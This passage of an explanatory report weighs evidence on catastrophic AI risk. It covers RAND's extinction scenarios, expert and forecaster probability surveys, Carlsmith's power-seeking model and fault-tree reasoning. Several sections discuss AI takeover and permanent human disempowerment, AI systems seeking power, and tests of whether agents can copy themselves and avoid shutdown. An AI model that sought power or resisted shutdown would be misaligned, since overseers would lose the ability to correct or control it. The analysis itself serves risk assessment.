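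This reply points to a gap in RAND's reasoning. Much of the difficulty in the RAND scenarios comes from people who resist, hide or rebuild, and an AI system that had already defeated those people would face much less difficulty. Isolated communities that survived a pandemic would not be safe for long if nobody could protect them. Monitoring the air for dangerous gases would not help either if the AI system ran the monitoring network.

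But the reply assumes the hardest step in the argument about loss of control, that some AI systems gain influence people can't reverse. Rotterdam is weak evidence for that step. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and the occupiers depended on soldiers and Dutch officials to run the country. The occupation ended five years later, after other countries defeated Germany. An AI system that controlled the whole world would have no outside enemy to defeat it, but it would start without an army and still have to take and keep control.

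The Observatory also objects that a superintelligence would not have to choose from RAND's list of methods. That is true, but it puts the claim beyond testing, because no study could rule out a method that nobody is able to describe. Walsh calls this an annoying catch-22, and ranks unimaginable methods as the least probable of his five scenarios. (It is hard to see how anyone could rank them with confidence.)

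RAND's study gives good reason to think that a deliberate extinction attempt would be very difficult while people can still fight back. The Observatory shows that this difficulty might largely disappear after a permanent loss of control. Neither establishes how likely such a loss is, which is mostly what they disagree about.

Vermeer and the Observatory also disagree about what to do. Vermeer rejects a halt to AI development because it would give up large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching more closely for new diseases and investing in AI safety research. The Observatory considers this far too relaxed. But each measure would make an attack harder whether a person or an AI system was behind it, so both sides have reason to support them.

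### Catastrophe without extinction

Even if RAND is right that some people would survive, the death toll could be enormous. An event that kills a tenth of humanity meets the forecasters' threshold for catastrophe and leaves about 7.4 billion people alive. Vermeer's 99.99% lethal disease would kill almost ten times as many people as that threshold requires without counting as extinction.

| Means | What could happen short of extinction | What extinction would also require |
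|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions die at once, and billions may starve | Killing the people whom blast, radiation and famine had spared |
| Pathogens | A pandemic kills a tenth of humanity or more | Reaching every isolated community |
| Carbon dioxide | Harvests fail and species die out over decades | Probably impossible by this means, in RAND's judgement |
| More potent greenhouse gases | Faster warming destroys farms and ecosystems | Enough heat to make even the poles uninhabitable |
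| Lasting AI control | People permanently lose power, perhaps with few deaths | A motive or side effect that kills everyone, and time |

A nuclear war could far exceed the forecasters' threshold without causing human extinction. Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a US–Russian war would kill more than five billion people, about six times that threshold. A government that took "not an extinction risk" to mean "safe" would be ignoring what might be the worst disaster in human history.

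A takeover that killed about a million people worldwide, as the Rotterdam comparison implies, would fall short even of Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths, but it could still be an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore list permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome.

Human survival is a particularly poor measure of harm to ecosystems. RAND's team expects people to endure severe warming by moving towards the poles, but corals and many trees could not move fast enough. Rapid warming of 6°C might cause global biodiversity to collapse, yet could still leave millions of people alive in the far north.

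## How likely do analysts think an AI catastrophe is, and can the numbers be trusted?

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe needs some idea of how likely one is, as well as where the causal chain leading to it might break. Researchers have tried to estimate the probability by asking experts, multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, and comparing AI with dangers that engineers already regulate. Their estimates range from less than 0.1% to more than 50%.

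### The main surveys

The forecasters' threshold for catastrophe comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together specialists in particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a recent round about catastrophes that AI directly causes. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports the institute's figures from late spring 2026.

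The research group AI Impacts polls people who publish at leading AI conferences. It released its latest results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the most detailed survey of individual AI risks.

| Survey | Event | Deadline | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% |
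| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | AI experts | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Superforecasters | 2.13% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | AI experts | 12% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | Superforecasters | 2.4% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | AI experts | 5% |
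| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| MIT and Queensland, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | 272 experts on AI risk | At least 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 |

The tournament and LEAP figures are medians. In 2022 both groups thought AI was several times more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill everyone, which fits RAND's finding that extinction is much harder to cause.

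Superforecasters' estimate for 2100 has hardly changed since then, but their estimate for 2030 has risen tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. The experts in the newer panel gave 0.3% for 2030, close to the 2022 experts' 0.35%, but their figure for 2100 was much lower than the 2022 experts' figure. They were different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that anyone became less worried. When LEAP panellists assumed rapid AI progress, the estimates of both experts and superforecasters roughly doubled.

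Campaigners quote the AI Impacts figure most. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% of recipients replied. Nobody knows whether the people who didn't reply are less worried. If 51% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, but only 20% of the others would have, the share among all the researchers contacted would be about 23%. AI Impacts also thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

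The wording of a question can change the answers by decades. Researchers in the same survey expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds like almost the same event, the date was 2098, 56 years later.

These answers also predate the incidents of 2026. In December 2024, 34% of respondents preferred slower AI progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, although the questions differed.

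Researchers can give a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe and still worry more about other things. In another study, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk first. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics complain speculation about the future distracts people from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

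### Eighteen risks out of twenty-four

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons, and can then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. The study ran one round a month from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

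For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Putting 15 points on the top level meant giving a 15% chance of catastrophe within five years. The experts did this twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The threshold of a million deaths is lower than Bostrom and Ćirković's ten million and the forecasters' roughly 800 million. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

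Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The average was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or of harm that "could kill millions". But that figure also includes financial losses with no deaths.

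Precautions lowered the estimates for every risk, but five stayed above 10%. Environmental harm was one of them, at 12%, the same as dangerous capabilities and as weapons and cyberattacks. By comparison, the estimate for competition between AI developers fell from 17% to 7%. The experts seem to have thought ordinary precautions would do little to reduce AI's demand for energy and materials. One wrote that large models and their infrastructure would continue to consume energy and strain resources.

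That harm is gradual and could meet the financial threshold without any sudden disaster. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that each tonne of carbon dioxide causes $190 of damage. On that estimate, five years of emissions from all data centres at the present rate would cause about $166 billion of damage, most of it much later. Saeri and colleagues also gave the experts a separate scale for environmental damage, so it is unclear which threshold the experts had in mind. The 12% should not be read as the chance that AI will make ecosystems collapse by 2030.

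The panel may also be more worried than most experts, because some members put themselves forward and all of them specialise in AI risk. Saeri and colleagues note that in earlier studies, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did.

### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The estimates of 3%, 10% and 21.5% cover different outcomes and periods, so their average, 11.5%, is not the probability of any event. The 3% is the chance of extinction by 2100, the 10% includes permanent disempowerment at any time, and the 21.5% includes losing $100 billion by 2030.

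Individual estimates have the same problem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from AI researchers, and one person could hold all three without contradiction because their deadlines and conditions differ. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, with no deadline in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

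Even within one survey, the mean and median can differ widely. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is nearly 18%. The mean answer to AI Impacts' question is likewise well above the median because some researchers gave very high figures.

The Delphi figures can't be added together either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same disaster. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined probability, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures because the categories overlap.

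Agreement between estimates is weak evidence if they all draw on the same sources. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models an earlier version of AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle nine-tenths of human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as independent judgements, since they probably repeat published surveys and other human writing.

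### Carlsmith's six steps

Analysts can also estimate a probability by multiplying the chances of the steps in a pathway, each given the ones before it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Carlsmith, uses this method for the period up to 2070. Its six steps roughly follow the loss-of-control argument. The 14% mentioned earlier covers only the first four steps.

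| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand strategy and outperform people at important work | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
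| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to his inputs are enough to produce this increase. If the two 40% figures became 60%, the result would be 11.6%, and if they became 20%, it would be 1.3%. Most people would struggle to say why either figure should be 40% rather than 60%. When other researchers reviewed Carlsmith's argument, their overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%.

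The calculation is more useful for locating disagreements than for settling them. If two people put the risk at 1% and 12%, they can see whether they disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems or about how well people could resist unsafe ones. Evidence on either point would then help narrow the disagreement.

Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity might survive. They treat the four possibilities described earlier (scientific obstacles, a ban, harmless goals, and reliable oversight) as layers of safety, all of which would have to fail for AI to destroy humanity. They argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in these layers to rule out a significant risk. Whether that is true depends on what counts as significant. Someone who thought each layer had a 68% chance of working, even after the earlier ones had failed, would put the chance of destruction at about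 1%. They would need 90% confidence in every layer to put it at 0.01%.

### Routes that add and steps that multiply

Engineers combine both kinds of reasoning in a fault tree, which starts from a disaster and works backwards to its causes. An "or" gate means any one of several causes is enough, while an "and" gate means all of them have to happen.

Take an invented tree in which a catastrophe needs a dangerous event *and* a failed emergency response. The dangerous event could be an AI-assisted attack (4% likely) *or* an AI system escaping control (5%). If the two are independent:

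chance of either event = 1 − (0.96 × 0.95) = 8.8%

If the response fails 10% of the time, the chance of catastrophe is 8.8% × 10%, or about 0.9%.

Leaving out a route makes the estimate too low. An analyst who considered only the attack would get 0.4%. Carlsmith's model leaves out engineered pandemics and nuclear war, so its result would be too low if read as the total risk from AI. Sienicki and Sienicki list four interacting routes to disaster: AI systems with the wrong goals, human misuse, failures within organisations, and competition that pushes companies to release unsafe systems.

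At an "or" gate, treating linked routes as independent instead makes the combined probability too high. If the attack happened only when a system also escaped control, the chance of at least one of the two events would be 5%, not 8.8%. The 85% calculated from the Delphi figures could be far too high for this reason.

At an "and" gate, ignoring a link between events usually makes the result too low. For example, an AI system that escaped control might also disable the phones and computers that emergency services use. If such links raised the chance of a failed response from 10% to 50%, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.9% to 4.4%. The tree should therefore use the chance that the response fails *given* that the earlier event has happened, as Carlsmith tries to do.

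### RAND's six hazards

In a 2024 RAND report for the US government, Moon, LaTourrette and colleagues compared six global hazards. They decided how governments should manage each hazard based on how widely its harm would spread and how good the evidence about that harm was, and deliberately did not focus on probabilities. They treated AI largely as an amplifier of other dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage, but also considered whether people might lose power to it.

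The table gives a rough picture of the evidence available for each hazard. It is not RAND's own rating.

| Hazard | Evidence about how likely it is |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | Craters, and telescope surveys that have found nearly all large nearby asteroids |
| Supervolcano | Geological traces of past eruptions |
| Severe pandemic | Centuries of natural outbreaks, but very few deliberate ones |
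| Rapid and severe climate change | Physics, measurements and past climates, with uncertain thresholds |
| Nuclear war | One war in which a country used nuclear weapons, and several false alarms |
| AI | Tests and small incidents, but no past catastrophe |

A hazard can be large even when the evidence about it is poor, but poor evidence changes what a government should do about it. Astronomers can calculate which asteroids will miss the Earth and concentrate on the rest. With AI, more of the early effort has to go into finding out how the danger works, alongside precautions that would be worthwhile in any case. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, some of the same researchers (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) later tried a new method of assessing AI risk, deriving three indicators from models that ecologists use to study populations and ecosystems.

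### Would the estimates be acceptable for a dam?

Regulators of dangerous structures set tolerability limits, which are the highest probabilities of failure they will normally accept. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a web page about AI scenarios, gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for an existing dam. To compare this with a forecast for 2100, it uses:

1 − P = (1 − p)⁷⁵

Here P is the chance of disaster by 2100 and p is the yearly chance, assuming it stays the same for 75 years. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, half the dam limit. The AI experts' 3% comes to about 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the limit. The AI Impacts figure can't be converted to a yearly chance because the question had no deadline.

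The 10% chance over five years in the Delphi study is about 2% a year, or 200 times the dam limit. Saeri and colleagues write that such a figure would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. Neil Thompson of MIT, a member of their team, makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation.

The dam limit is hard to apply to AI, however. Dam engineers can inspect the concrete, and they have records of failures at thousands of other dams. If a dam exceeds the limit, its owner can lower the water or strengthen the wall, then calculate how much the risk has fallen. Nobody can yet measure or reduce the risk from an AI system with similar confidence.

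The consequences of a dam failure and human extinction differ even more. If each of the world's roughly 60,000 large dams had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, about six would fail annually. Other regions could help the survivors of a dam failure, but human extinction would leave nobody to provide help.

Dam regulators demand lower probabilities when more people could die. The US Army Corps of Engineers' guidelines set a limit of about 1 in 1,000 a year for a failure that would kill one person and 1 in a million for one that would kill 1,000. Extending this rule to 800 million deaths would give a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year. An asteroid impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs is thousands of times more likely. No government could show that AI, or almost anything else, met such a limit.

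Two principles from dam safety are still reasonable for AI. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it should be, and the owner should have to show that the structure is safe. Dam safety's probability limits are of little use for AI until someone can reliably measure how close an AI system is to them.

### The case against using probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to ordinary technologies such as electricity, think governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates at all. They explain why in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

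Analysts have no reference class, or set of comparable cases, for extinction caused by AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash because they have data on millions of similar drivers. Analysts could base an estimate for AI on past technologies, none of which ended humanity, or on the many species that humans have wiped out, and they would reach very different answers.

Scientists can predict some unprecedented events because they have a good theory of them. Astronomers, for example, can calculate an asteroid's path even if it has never hit anything. No such theory exists for AI, which is one of its main differences from climate change.

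That leaves personal judgement, which deserves trust if the person has a good track record. But superforecasters earned their records on short-term questions with known outcomes, many of them about fairly common events. It is very hard to check anyone's skill at forecasting rare events. If a forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 100 independent events whose real chance is 1%, there is a 37% probability that none of them happens. The forecaster would then look accurate despite underestimating each risk by a factor of ten.

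Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related objection about scientific claims in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Hinton still calls a 10% chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable, but he concedes that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

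Short-term AI forecasts are easier to check, and they give some reason for caution. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts were asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had even closed. Within nine months, the panel had also raised its expectations of AI's overall impact. The panellists thought catastrophe was about twice as likely if progress was rapid, so if they underestimated progress, they could have underestimated the danger too.

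Publishers can also misstate what forecasters meant. The Forecasting Research Institute once presented 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, then corrected it after a blogger, titotal, objected. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts had predicted that 23% of panellists would later choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to actual AI progress.

### Decisions imply probabilities anyway

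Defenders of probabilities reply that a government can't avoid them, because any choice about a danger treats it as more or less likely. Suppose a safety programme costs $20 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The programme pays for itself if:

probability × ½ × $10 trillion > $20 billion

This is true when the probability is above 0.4%. A government that rejects the programme because of its cost is acting as if the probability were lower, even if it refuses to give a number. On this view, it is better to state the estimate openly so that others can criticise it.

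The reply is right that the government still has to choose even if it refuses to estimate the risk. But this shows only that the government has to decide whether the risk is above or below 0.4%, not that anyone can tell 1% from 3%. Officials may also have other reasons for their choice, such as fairness or the programme's usefulness against ordinary cyberattacks.

Rough estimates are therefore good enough for some decisions but not others. If a precaution is worthwhile even at a 0.01% probability of catastrophe, nearly everyone in these surveys has reason to support it, whereas very few do if it is worthwhile only above 50%. If the break-even point is 2%, the decision depends on whose estimate the government believes, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply fully. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about AI.

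### What would change forecasters' minds

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Discussion did little to bring the two groups closer together.

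The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A clear yes would give the sceptics reason to worry more, while the concerned group could worry less if systems kept failing such tests. But the institute expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

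Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, helps to explain why. It multiplies a person's odds by the strength of the evidence. If a test result is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, a sceptic at 0.12% should move to about 1.2%, and a concerned forecaster at 20% to about 71%. Moving the sceptic to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely in the dangerous world.

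Part of the dispute was about timing. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included major falls in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics could therefore see a substantial chance of serious harm eventually and still doubt that it would come this century. They would have most reason to change their minds if AI gained real-world power much faster than they expected.

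The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is only partial evidence about AI systems that escape control, because the agents did not have to survive attempts to shut them down. Both groups would learn more from testing whether the agents could do so in a securely isolated network than from another survey.
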